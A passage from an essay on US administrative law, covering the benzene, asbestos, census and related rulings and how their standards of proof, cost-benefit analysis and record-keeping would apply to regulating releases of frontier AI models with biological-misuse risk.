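OSHA predicted that the new 1 ppm limit would still result in 10 deaths per 1,000 workers, but went no lower for feasibility reasons, according to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016). The predicted risk was ten times the risk in Stevens's second example. NIOSH had recommended a limit of 0.1 ppm.

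The delay probably caused deaths. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 extra leukemia deaths. The estimate assumes that risk falls in proportion to exposure, which was part of the original dispute. The Court was responsible for only part of the delay, since OSHA took seven years to issue a new rule.

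Regulators can also use the significant-risk test to justify regulating less. In the 1980s the Labor Department declined to lower dust limits for cottonseed oil mills because it did not have enough evidence of a significant risk. According to a Justice Department brief, the medical experts had unanimously recommended health monitoring for these workers.

### Lead in petrol and the Bazelon–Leventhal dispute

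Four years before the benzene decision, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, let a regulator act on less certain evidence. In 1973 the EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The law allowed this if emissions from a fuel additive "will endanger the public health or welfare". People also absorb lead from food, water and paint, so it was hard to isolate the harm done by petrol.

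A three-judge panel rejected the rule 2–1. It held that the EPA had applied the wrong legal standard and that its evidence was too weak in any case, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule 5–4 in 1976. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Wright read "endanger" to cover a threat of harm as well as harm that had already happened. The court let the EPA rely on incomplete and conflicting studies and did not require step-by-step proof of cause and effect. The judges disagreed deeply about such precautionary action, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976).

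Two judges in the Ethyl majority disagreed about what courts should do with technical evidence. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought it was dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to assess scientific studies. He wanted courts to make agencies follow procedures that exposed their reasoning to scientists and the public, who could then find mistakes. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether a decision was reasonable, or they would be approving decisions they did not understand.

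The Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). The Atomic Energy Commission had made a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear waste without letting opponents cross-examine its witnesses. The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Bazelon, found the procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously, holding that courts generally cannot add to the rulemaking procedures Congress has prescribed, though agencies may. Leventhal's approach survived, and *State Farm* is an example of it.

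Bazelon's idea still makes sense as advice to legislators. Few judges could evaluate a developer's tests for biological weapons knowledge, but outside experts might find errors quickly if they could question the people who designed the tests. After Vermont Yankee, Congress or the agency would have to provide for that questioning in advance.

### Deference on nuclear waste and scrutiny of foam insulation

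The waste dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that waste, once permanently buried, would release no harmful radiation. No permanent repository existed, so this was a prediction. The Court upheld the assumption without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and offset it with cautious estimates elsewhere.

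The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had first rejected the benzene limit, took a much stricter approach the same year. The case concerned urea-formaldehyde foam. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), installers had put the foam into the walls of more than 500,000 American homes since 1976. The agency had received more than 600 health complaints. In a laboratory study, 20 percent of rats breathing formaldehyde had developed nasal cancer after 18 months, according to the CPSC's *Formaldehyde Study From National Academy Of Sciences*. The agency banned the foam from homes and schools in 1982.

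The Consumer Product Safety Commission had used Global 79, the program that California later used for benzene, to estimate the human cancer risk at up to 51 cases per million people. In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit objected that one experiment with about 240 rats could not support so precise an estimate, since a difference of 20 rats would have changed it drastically. The court also faulted the Commission's measurements in homes, many of which it had tested because residents had complained. The court held that the Commission lacked substantial evidence, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983).

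The CPSC asked for a rehearing and said the court had made significant factual and legal errors. The Solicitor General then decided not to appeal, although he said he did not disagree with the ban's merit, according to the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*. The agency still considered the foam hazardous but had to settle for monitoring sales and possible health effects (CPSC, 1983).

Different legal standards explain part of the contrast. The foam ban needed "substantial evidence" of an unreasonable risk, which many judges treat as a stricter test than arbitrary-and-capricious review, while the EPA only had to show that lead endangered health. But the judges in Gulf South also demanded a degree of certainty that animal studies can rarely provide. Their approach is hard to reconcile with the deference in Baltimore Gas two months later.

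An agency that follows both the benzene decision and Gulf South has to estimate the size of a risk without claiming more precision than its data allow. Its best defence is probably to give a range and state its assumptions. Judicial deference does not always favour caution. In Baltimore Gas, the Court deferred to an optimistic prediction that helped nuclear plants get licences. If courts deferred in the same way to an AI regulator, they would uphold its decision to approve a model as readily as its decision to block one.

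### What Loper Bright changed

In *Loper Bright*, fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The Supreme Court used the case to overrule *Chevron* (1984), under which courts deferred to agencies on ambiguous statutes. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the APA, which requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". The decision left in place the same section's deferential review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices. Roberts also accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". A court then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency used it reasonably.

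In the benzene case, whether the statute required a finding of significant risk was a question of law. Marshall argued that the Court should respect OSHA's reasonable answer, but *Loper Bright* makes that argument much weaker today. A court would still give OSHA some leeway on how many leukemia cases benzene causes at 10 ppm, which is a question of fact and prediction. Stevens and Marshall agreed that whether that number is significant is largely a policy judgment.

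The line can be hard to draw in practice. If a law let a regulator block models that pose an "unreasonable risk of catastrophe", judges would decide what those words mean. If they read the words narrowly, the regulator could lose before anyone considered its evidence. A legislature could reduce this danger by specifying how much risk is enough, or by expressly leaving that choice to the regulator.

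### The burden of proof for catastrophic AI risk

Suppose a US regulator wants to stop the release of an AI model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, and the law is worded like the one in the benzene case. The regulator would have to show that the model more likely than not poses a significant risk, but not that an attack is more likely than not. A well-supported finding of a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe could be enough, since Stevens thought a risk of one death per 1,000 exposed people might be significant.

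Supporting that number would be harder than it was for benzene. The regulator might know that volunteers with the model's help completed more steps of a harmless laboratory procedure than volunteers without it. To work out the chance of an attack from that result, it would have to estimate how many people would try, which steps they would still fail, and whether the police would catch them first. Each estimate could change the answer as much as the choice of curve did in the table. OSHA could start from deaths at high doses, but the regulator would have no AI-assisted biological attacks to count. Marshall's warning about paralysis or false precision therefore applies more strongly here.

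A legislature can put the burden of proof on the developer instead. Stevens noted that Congress had done this for pesticides, whose manufacturers must establish that their products remain safe. Under such a rule, a developer would lose if the evidence about its model were evenly balanced. A safety case also places the burden on the developer. But the law would have to specify how much risk is acceptable. OSHA had in effect asked industry to prove that a level of benzene carried no risk at all, which Stevens called a "concededly impossible burden". Requiring AI developers to prove the same about their models would amount to a ban.

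Stevens pointed out that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests even below the exposure limit, and use the results to check its assumptions. An AI law could similarly take the less drastic step of requiring testing and incident reports for models that do not yet meet the threshold for restrictions. The regulator would then have better evidence if it later needed to make the risk finding.

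Without any such law, a developer does not have to make a finding before it releases a model. It could publish a deployment justification stating that there is no proof of significant risk. The biosecurity researcher from the opening example would then have to produce that proof, probably without access to the model's full test results.

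## The asbestos ban: economic analysis as a ground for striking down safety rules

OSHA lost the benzene case because it had not found a significant risk. The EPA did not have that problem with asbestos, which scientists agreed caused cancer, and it spent ten years preparing a ban. A federal appeals court still struck down most of the ban in 1991, mainly because of how the agency had compared the ban's costs with the lives it would save.

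### A decade of preparation

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict a chemical already on the market if it posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Section 6 listed the possible restrictions, from a total ban down to warning labels and public notices. It required the agency to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements".

*Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) reports that the EPA chose asbestos as its test case for section 6. The agency announced its plans in 1979, and its experts reviewed more than 100 studies. The file eventually ran to 45,000 pages. The EPA spent part of the next decade arguing with the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which held up the rule and wanted the agency to put a dollar value on the lives the rule would save. Agency staff opposed this on principle.

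The EPA's final rule of July 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996. The agency estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Discounting counts future costs and benefits as worth less than present ones.

### The defects the court found

In the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), Judge Jerry Smith reviewed the ban under the "substantial evidence" test, as the court had done with foam insulation. He accepted that the EPA could treat all types of asbestos as equally dangerous, and that it could ban new uses and products that had already left the US market. But he found that the agency had not justified banning products still on sale.

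Smith mainly objected that the EPA had compared only two situations, a total ban and no further regulation under the statute. The five options it analysed in detail were all bans with different dates. The agency never calculated how many lives warning labels or tighter workplace controls would save, or what they would cost. Smith held that it had to start with the least burdensome option and then consider more burdensome ones in turn.

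He went further and wrote that a ban could not stand if "any other regulation" would achieve an acceptable level of risk. Rothschild thinks the first criticism was fair but the second was absurd, because a challenger can always describe one more alternative. She notes that agencies normally analyse three or four alternatives.

The EPA had also counted lives saved only up to 2000, although a 20-year-old starting work at the time would have faced workplace risks for more than 30 years after that. The agency called the lives saved after 2000 "unquantified benefits" and used them to defend bans that looked very expensive. Smith agreed that benefits an agency cannot measure may decide a close case. But the EPA could have measured these benefits, and it had left a large share of them unmeasured by choosing such a short period.

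The EPA also failed to properly assess the risk from substitute pipe, even though it conceded that making plastic or iron pipe might cause about as many cancers as making asbestos pipe. A study the agency had commissioned left open whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe on older cars. Smith required the EPA to deal with credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, but not to test every substitute. Rothschild replies that the judges believed industry too readily, and that European drivers already used asbestos-free brakes. Charles Elkins, who had run the EPA's toxic substances office, later recalled that the agency had analyzed the substitutes but written up the analysis badly. If so, better reasons might have saved this part of the rule without any new research.

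Finally, the EPA had introduced a new method after its public hearings closed. Where it had no measurements of asbestos exposure for a job, it used figures from similar jobs. For gaskets, which seal joints in machinery, this raised the estimated number of lives saved from about 7 to 32. Opponents had no chance to question the method before the agency relied on it.

### The cost of each life saved

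Smith divided the cost of each product ban by the number of lives it would save. For asbestos-cement pipe, the EPA predicted three lives saved at a cost of $128 million to $227 million:

$128 million ÷ 3 = about $43 million per life

$227 million ÷ 3 = about $76 million per life

The gasket ban would save 32 lives at a cost of $207 million to $263 million, or $6 million to $8 million per life. The roof shingle ban would be the least cost-effective. It would cost $23 million to $34 million and save 0.32 of a statistical life, or $72 million to $106 million per life.

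The rule as a whole cost much less per life saved. Dividing $450 million to $800 million by 202 lives gives about $2 million to $4 million per life, an average kept low by the ban on asbestos in brakes, which accounted for most of the lives saved. EPA guidelines from 1983 valued a life at between $400,000 and $7 million. The average was within that range, but a few of the bans cost many times more per life than the agency was normally willing to spend.

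These figures also depend on when discounting starts. The EPA discounted at 3 percent a year from the date a worker breathed in the asbestos. Smith said it should have discounted from the date of injury, since asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. With 25 years between exposure and diagnosis, his method divides the EPA's count of lives by a further 1.03^25, or about 2.09, so each life counts for less than half as much.

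| Product | Cost per life, discounted from exposure | From diagnosis 10 years later | From diagnosis 25 years later | From diagnosis 40 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | $43–76 million | $57–102 million | $89–158 million | $139–247 million |
| Gaskets | $6–8 million | $9–11 million | $14–17 million | $21–27 million |

Smith argued that an agency that discounts future costs should treat future benefits the same way. The discount rate can matter even more than the date from which discounting starts. OMB had recommended 10 percent, at which a death 25 years away counts for less than a tenth as much as a death today. A congressional subcommittee that investigated the dispute advised the EPA not to discount over the years before a disease appears, because it feared that doing so would prevent the regulation of many slow-acting carcinogens.

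### What happened to the EPA's power

The Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case, and the government did not take it to the Supreme Court. The EPA never reissued the ban, and for the next 25 years it did not try to ban any other existing chemical under section 6. Many people blamed the statute, but Rothschild's archival research points to politics and low morale at the agency. E. Donald Elliott, the EPA's general counsel at the time, thought the judges only wanted evidence that the agency had considered milder measures and had a rational basis for rejecting them.

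Rothschild also argues that the EPA could have shown that the ban was worth its cost. Using the agency's 1984 data, she adds deaths that it left out and values each life at $3.7 million. At a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are about $7.5 billion and the costs $5.8 billion. At 10 percent, the benefits are $1.4 billion, less than the $1.9 billion cost. The case was harder to make by 1989, when industry had already dropped several asbestos products. She values the 202 lives in the final rule at about $330 million, less than the lowest cost estimate. To show a net benefit, the EPA would have had to add deaths among the general public, but the National Academy of Sciences had warned that its own estimates of that risk were not definitive.

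In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and barred the EPA from considering cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The agency must still consider cost when it chooses a restriction. Democrats accepted stronger limits on state chemical laws in exchange for Republican votes. Rothschild considers this a bad bargain because the EPA's underlying problem was its failure to quantify harm.

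The EPA used the amended law in March 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only raw asbestos known to be imported into the country. The rule covers gaskets, replacement brakes and the filters some chlorine plants use, with phase-out periods of months to years. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the agency began to reconsider the rule in 2025 but gave up that July.

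Chemical industry associations argued in court that the ban went too far, while a union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, decided on November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge because no challenger had proved standing. The industry associations had not shown which affected companies were their members. The steelworkers' union described thousands of exposed workers without naming one. Gelman reports that firefighters cited data showing that they develop mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, at twice the normal rate, but that the court called their claim of increased risk too speculative.

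The rule therefore remains in force, but no court has ruled on its reasoning. That September, another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses. The 2016 amendment has not made such bans safe from challenge. The firefighters' defeat is also discouraging for the biosecurity researcher who objects to an AI model's release, because she too could point only to an increased risk.

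### Three later rulings on costs

Courts have demanded economic analysis under other statutes as well. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit vacated a rule that would have let long-term shareholders with at least 3 percent of a company's votes put their own board candidates in the company's voting materials. The law required the SEC to consider effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation. The court held that the agency had neither properly estimated what companies would spend on contested elections nor explained why it could not, and that it had relied on weak studies for the rule's benefits. The SEC did not reissue the rule, although Congress had expressly authorised such a rule in 2010.

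The Supreme Court required less in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The Clean Air Act directed the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if doing so was "appropriate and necessary", and the agency decided, without considering cost, that it was. It later estimated that the regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year. The quantifiable benefits of cutting toxic emissions were $4 million to $6 million a year, but the equipment used to cut them would also reduce soot and other pollution, which brought total estimated benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

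By five votes to four, the justices held that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate. Justice Scalia did not require a formal analysis that put a dollar value on every effect. Applying the Chenery rule, he also refused to uphold the decision on the basis of the larger benefits, because the EPA had not relied on them when it made its finding. A lower court left the emission limits in force while the EPA wrote a new finding, which it issued in 2016. By then, many plants had already installed the equipment.

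In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit reviewed a rule that made companies disclose their daily purchases of their own shares and explain why they were buying them. The SEC said it could not quantify many of the rule's effects, and the court faulted it for not considering commenters' suggestions for doing so with existing data. The court gave the SEC 30 days to fix the rule, refused to extend the deadline, and vacated the rule in December 2023.

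This last case bears directly on AI because the rule required private companies to give reasons. The court rejected the companies' argument that this violated their right to free speech. The rule failed only because the regulator had not justified it. A US agency that ordered frontier developers to publish deployment justifications might also have to show that the benefits of disclosure were worth the cost, and those benefits would be hard to measure.

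### Do the numbers help or hinder?

Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, defends the asbestos ruling as an example of courts preventing wasteful regulation. Society could use the money it spends replacing asbestos for something else, so he thinks an agency should have to show that it is reducing risk at a reasonable cost. The pipe ban supports him, because without the calculation for each product, few readers would have noticed that the EPA proposed to spend at least $128 million to save three lives, or that the substitute might kill as many people.

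Critics reply that harms nobody can measure count as zero. The best evidence is the 1980s rule on lead in petrol, which OMB presented as a model for the asbestos analysis. Rothschild found that the lead rule passed its cost-benefit test because cars would need less maintenance. The health benefits that the EPA could put in dollars would not have been enough, although lead was known to be harmful.

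The critics also complain that well-funded challengers gain a veto. Industry usually knows more than the agency about its own costs and can pay experts to propose alternatives that the agency then has to answer. Business groups brought all three of the later cases. Well-funded challenges can still fail, as the chemical associations' did in 2026, but a challenger needs to find only one serious gap in an analysis that may run to thousands of pages.

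Both sides have a point, and the courts' more moderate demand addresses much of each side's concern. An agency should measure what it can and explain why it cannot measure the rest. The EPA failed to do this in 1989 when it left out saved lives that it could have counted. But a court demands too much when it treats an honest explanation of uncertainty as missing evidence.

### A rare catastrophe

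Suppose a US regulator wants to delay the release of an AI model until its developer adds protections against biological misuse. The delay would cost $100 million. An attack would kill a million people, and the regulator values each life at $10 million, so the loss would be $10 trillion. The regulator's experts think the delay would reduce the probability of an attack by between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit is that reduction multiplied by the loss.

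| Reduction in probability | Expected lives saved | Expected benefit | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $1 billion | $1 million |

The delay is as poor value as the ban on asbestos shingles at the bottom of the range, and better value than the asbestos rule as a whole at the top. If the regulator reports the middle row as its best estimate, the costs and benefits are equal. If it treats the two extremes as equally likely and averages them, the expected benefit is $505 million, about five times the cost. If it gives no number for the benefit, the analysis contains only the $100 million cost.

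The regulator could instead publish the break-even point. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability by more than 1 in 100,000 ($100 million divided by $10 trillion). The regulator would then use test results and expert judgment to argue that the actual reduction is larger, and opponents could dispute that specific claim. OMB's 2003 guidance recommended this kind of threshold analysis for important effects that agencies cannot quantify. A court as strict as the one in the asbestos case might still reject it.

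Smith's suspicion of unmeasured benefits is also relevant here. If the regulator assumed a billion deaths instead of a million, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 100 million, and almost any restriction would pass. The regulator would therefore have to defend its estimate of the catastrophe's size as carefully as its estimate of the probability.

The regulator would also have to examine milder options. Suppose the developer could release the model immediately but limit its advanced biology functions to vetted users, and that this cost $10 million and achieved 90 percent of the risk reduction. The full delay would then cost another $90 million for the remaining 10 percent. That extra spending breaks even only if the delay's total risk reduction is about 1 in 11,000, near the top of the experts' range. The regulator could defend the milder measure far more easily, but would learn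 this only by making the comparison the EPA skipped.

A developer deciding for itself has no duty to make these calculations, and it would get a different result if it counted only its own interests. It would pay the $100 million, while most of the $10 trillion loss would fall on other people. Even if an attack would wipe out a company worth $100 billion, reducing the chance of that attack by 1 in 10,000 would be worth only $10 million to the company's owners. A developer that justifies deployment by weighing costs against benefits would need to specify whose losses it counts.

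## The census citizenship question: stated reasons, real reasons and the record

Lawyers call an official's stated reason a pretext when it looks adequate on paper but is not the real one. The EPA's economic analysis of asbestos was weak, but nobody doubted that the agency wanted a ban because asbestos causes cancer. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), by contrast, five Supreme Court justices rejected a decision about the US census because its stated reason appeared contrived. Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action on that ground.

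### The stated purpose

The US government counts the population every ten years and uses the results to distribute House seats and federal money. Until 1950 it usually asked every household about citizenship or place of birth. Later censuses asked only a sample, and by 2010 the government had moved the question to a separate survey of about 2.6 percent of households a year. The Census Bureau opposed returning the question to the full census because it expected some noncitizens not to respond.

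In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He wrote in a memo that the Justice Department had requested the question to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans diluting the votes of minorities. In vote-dilution cases, courts look at how many of a district's voting-age citizens belong to a minority group, and the department had asked for more detailed figures.

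The Bureau recommended using existing government records instead. Ross replied that these were missing for more than 10 percent of the population, and decided to use both the records and the question. The Bureau predicted that adding the question would lower the response rate among noncitizen households by 5.1 percent. Ross thought the evidence was inconclusive, partly because the Bureau had based its prediction on earlier questionnaires that asked more than 45 other questions.

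Eighteen states sued, along with cities and groups that work with immigrants. Some states had standing because they would lose federal money if the census missed as few as 2 percent of noncitizen households. The government objected that this harm depended on people illegally refusing to answer. The justices still found standing, unanimously, because past response rates made the refusals predictable. Critics of an AI model may also fear harm from other people's crimes, but they would have no such history to show that the crimes were predictable.

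### The pages that the government added

The government filed its administrative record on June 8, 2018. The record was 1,320 pages long, according to *Kravitz v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce*, a parallel case, and included the Justice Department's December 2017 request and the Bureau's analyses. It was consistent with Ross's earlier statement to a congressional committee that he was responding solely to the Justice Department.

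Thirteen days later the government added a new memo from Ross to the record as page 1321. The Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing Supplement to Administrative Record* (2018) said the memo would provide "further background and context". Ross disclosed in the memo that he had begun considering the question in early 2017, and that his own department had asked whether the Justice Department would request the question. The challengers argued that this meant the record was incomplete. The trial judge agreed, and the two sides settled on adding more than 12,000 pages. The judge also let the challengers question several officials under oath.

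The evidence showed that Ross started work on the question about a week after taking office, and it gave no hint that he was thinking of the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw his own task as finding the "best rationale". The director first tried and failed to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers became interested only after Ross contacted the Attorney General himself. Their letter drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff and advisers. When the Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

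### Adequate evidence and a contrived explanation

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for two different majorities of five. The first held that the evidence supported Ross's choice. Using records alone, the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. Adding the question would cut that number to 13.8 million, but would also produce about 500,000 wrong answers. The Bureau could not measure which method would produce larger errors overall, so the choice was Ross's. Justice Breyer and three colleagues disagreed because they thought the evidence showed that the question would make both the citizenship data and the population count less accurate.

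Those four justices joined Roberts in holding that the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". Roberts accepted that officials may take office with a policy in mind, look for allies, ask lawyers to find legal support and have unstated political reasons. But Ross had given only one reason, and the evidence did not fit it. Roberts wrote that agencies must offer genuine reasons that courts and the public can examine.

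The Court sent the decision back without ruling out a citizenship question. Ross could have tried again, but the government had told the justices it needed to finalise the questionnaire by the end of that month, as SCOTUSblog reported. The government gave up in July, and the 2020 census did not ask about citizenship.

Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, argued that the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. He pointed out that a senior Justice Department lawyer had drafted the request and five others had reviewed it. He also warned that opponents of almost any major policy could now allege pretext and use depositions and document requests to delay it. His example was a 2015 rule on internet providers, which critics said the regulator had adopted because President Obama told it to. Justice Alito wrote that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons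 were "his only reasons or his real reasons", according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

Thomas was right that pretext claims would continue, and a court made a pretext finding about the US government's 2026 actions against Anthropic. But his reading does not explain why the Justice Department showed so little interest in data it said it needed. The majority's rule is also narrower than he feared, since mixed motives are still lawful and few challengers will see 12,000 pages of an agency's internal papers.

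### How an agency compiles a record

The modern law on records comes from *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park, Inc v. Volpe* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a highway through a park in Memphis. By statute, the Secretary of Transportation could not fund such a road if a "feasible and prudent" alternative route existed. Secretary John Volpe approved it without making formal findings. The Court held that judges must review the full record that was before him when he decided. Because he had made no findings, they might also need to question the officials involved. If an official did explain the decision at the time, challengers must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before officials can be questioned.

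This limit is known as the Morgan rule, after a long dispute over stockyard charges in which a trial court heard testimony from the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision. The Supreme Court said in 1938 that courts should not probe a Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. It repeated this in 1941 and compared officials with judges, whom nobody may question about how they reached a judgment. Ross never had to testify in the census case. The Court found that the trial judge had ordered testimony too early, but that the added pages later justified most of it.

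Agency staff compile the record. The Department of the Interior's *Standardized Guidance on Compiling a Decision File and an Administrative Record* (2006) told staff to create a decision file while the decision was still developing. If the agency is sued, an official certifies the record, but a certified record can still omit documents. In a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, an Army Corps of Engineers official certified a record while stating that the agency had withheld "privileged, confidential, and non-record information".

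A challenger can ask the court to have the record completed or supplemented, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho treats as separate requests. Completing the record means adding documents the agency considered but left out, such as the 12,000 pages in the census case. Supplementing it means adding outside material, such as testimony. Both are hard to obtain because courts presume that an agency compiled its record properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise.

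### The privilege for drafts and advice

The deliberative-process privilege lets the government withhold documents that are pre-decisional (written by officials before the decision) and deliberative (containing opinions, advice or recommendations that helped to shape it). Its purpose is to encourage candour, since staff may avoid criticising a plan in writing if they expect opponents to read the criticism. The privilege does not cover purely factual material. A court can override it if a challenger's need for the documents outweighs the government's interest in secrecy, and some courts do not apply it when a case directly concerns officials' motives.

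The Supreme Court's *United States Fish and Wildlife Serv. v. Sierra Club, Inc* (2021) shows that it can be hard to tell a draft from a decision. The EPA had proposed a rule on structures that draw in water to cool industrial equipment. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2021) explains that the EPA had to consult two wildlife agencies because these structures could harm protected aquatic wildlife. The agencies drafted opinions on the 2013 version of the rule. The EPA then changed the rule significantly, and the agencies formally concluded that the new version was unlikely to harm any protected species. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested the drafts under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records.

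The Court voted seven to two to let the agencies withhold the drafts. The privilege covers such drafts even if they contain the agencies' last views on a proposal, according to SCOTUSblog's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club*. These drafts contained the agencies' last views on the 2013 version only because the EPA abandoned it.

Suppose a developer's staff draft a report calling a model unsafe, the company retrains the model, and the final report approves the new version. By the same reasoning, the company could withhold the draft, and our biosecurity researcher would then see the approval but not the problem the retraining was meant to fix.

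### Leaving deliberative papers out of the record

An agency that claims a privilege in court usually has to provide a privilege log, which lists the documents it is withholding and explains why. In *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2023, amended 2024), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit largely removed that requirement for deliberative papers in challenges to agency decisions. An environmental group had challenged logging and thinning around Walton Lake in Oregon. The panel held that deliberative papers are generally not part of the administrative record, so the Forest Service did not have to list them.

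The judges reasoned that internal advice is irrelevant because courts assess an agency by its stated reasons. The Chenery rule against after-the-fact rationales normally helps challengers, but in *Blue Mountains* the same focus on stated reasons let an agency withhold documents that might show it had other reasons. The 2024 amendment softened the ruling a little by making clear that the privilege does not cover facts the agency relied on, and that a judge can order a log in appropriate circumstances, such as after a showing of bad faith.

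Judge Berzon and three colleagues objected that agencies could now "sanitize" the record. The APA requires courts to review the "whole record", and the Ninth Circuit had often considered internal emails and drafts. Berzon argued that Overton Park and the Morgan rule concern testimony officials give after a decision, not documents they had in front of them when they made it. She also thought the exception for bad faith was nearly useless, because challengers cannot point to a suspicious document they do not know exists. In one Nevada case, the judge had to order a log before it came to light that a federal agency had left out 6,000 to 8,000 emails without checking whether they were deliberative.

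Berzon had the better argument on this point. Her approach would still have let the Forest Service withhold its staff's advice if it identified each document and justified the secrecy, as agencies already do in FOIA cases.

The D.C. Circuit adopted the stricter rule in 2019. The challengers told the Supreme Court that lower courts were divided, but in January 2025 the justices declined to take the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries*.

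If Ross's department had left out its deliberative papers and never filed page 1321, the challengers would probably have lost. The voting-rights explanation was adequate on its face, and the evidence in the first record supported the decision. The case also suggests that officials have less to fear from disclosure than the rationale for the privilege implies. The first record included the Bureau's analyses, and Ross still won on the evidence because he had explained why he disagreed with them.

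### What a developer would have to keep

The deliberative-process privilege belongs to the government, so a company cannot claim it. In an ordinary lawsuit, a company usually has to hand over relevant internal emails, except confidential communications with its lawyers. A law that required developers to keep a record of each deployment decision would have to specify whether the record includes drafts and advice, and would need separate rules for trade secrets.

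| Document | If the law excludes deliberative papers | If the law includes them or requires a log |
|---|---|---|
| Results of all dangerous-capability tests, including failed and repeated runs | In the record | In the record |
| Staff's draft interpretation of the results | Left out | In the record or the log |
| A specialist's memo opposing release | Left out, except for its facts | In the record or the log |
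| Launch-meeting notes: the discussion | Left out | In the record or the log |
| Launch-meeting notes: the decision and its conditions | In the record | In the record |

If the law covered only facts a developer "relied on", the developer could leave out an alarming test result by saying it had relied on a later, better one. A duty to keep every result that decision-makers or their staff considered would prevent this.

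Each rule would also affect what people write down. If outsiders could read everything, a specialist might raise doubts by phone rather than in writing, and managers might write meeting notes mainly to look good later. If the law excluded deliberative papers, the company could label its risk reports as drafts and never finalise them, or put awkward facts inside memos full of opinion. To limit both problems, the law could let a reviewer read the dissenting memos in private and require testing software to save results automatically. It could also require the published justification to state and answer the most serious internal objection, without naming the employee who raised it.

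The census case suggests what a pretextual justification for deploying an AI model might look like. Suppose executives fix a launch date and then ask two outside evaluators to endorse the model, and both refuse. A third agrees, signs a letter that the company largely wrote, and declines an offer of further testing. Under Roberts's reasoning, wanting to launch and then looking for support would not by itself be pretext. But if the company gave the third evaluator's opinion as its only reason for release, its internal emails would show that it had decided before getting that opinion. A reviewer would need the power to obtain those emails and act on them.

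If a regulator made the decision instead, its record would contain what the regulator had considered. Even a complete record would leave out a memo that never left the company, unless the law required the developer to submit it.

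## Greenhouse gases from cars: refusing to regulate, and later withdrawing the finding

The challengers in the census case had a published decision to attack, but an agency that ignores a problem publishes nothing, so there may be no reasons to examine. US law partly remedies this by letting interested persons petition an agency to make a rule and challenge a refusal in court. In October 1999, a group of 19 organisations petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. Their petition led to a Supreme Court victory in 2007, an official finding of danger in 2009 and national standards in 2010. The EPA withdrew the finding and the standards in February 2026, and its opponents are challenging that decision in court.

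### The refusal of 2003

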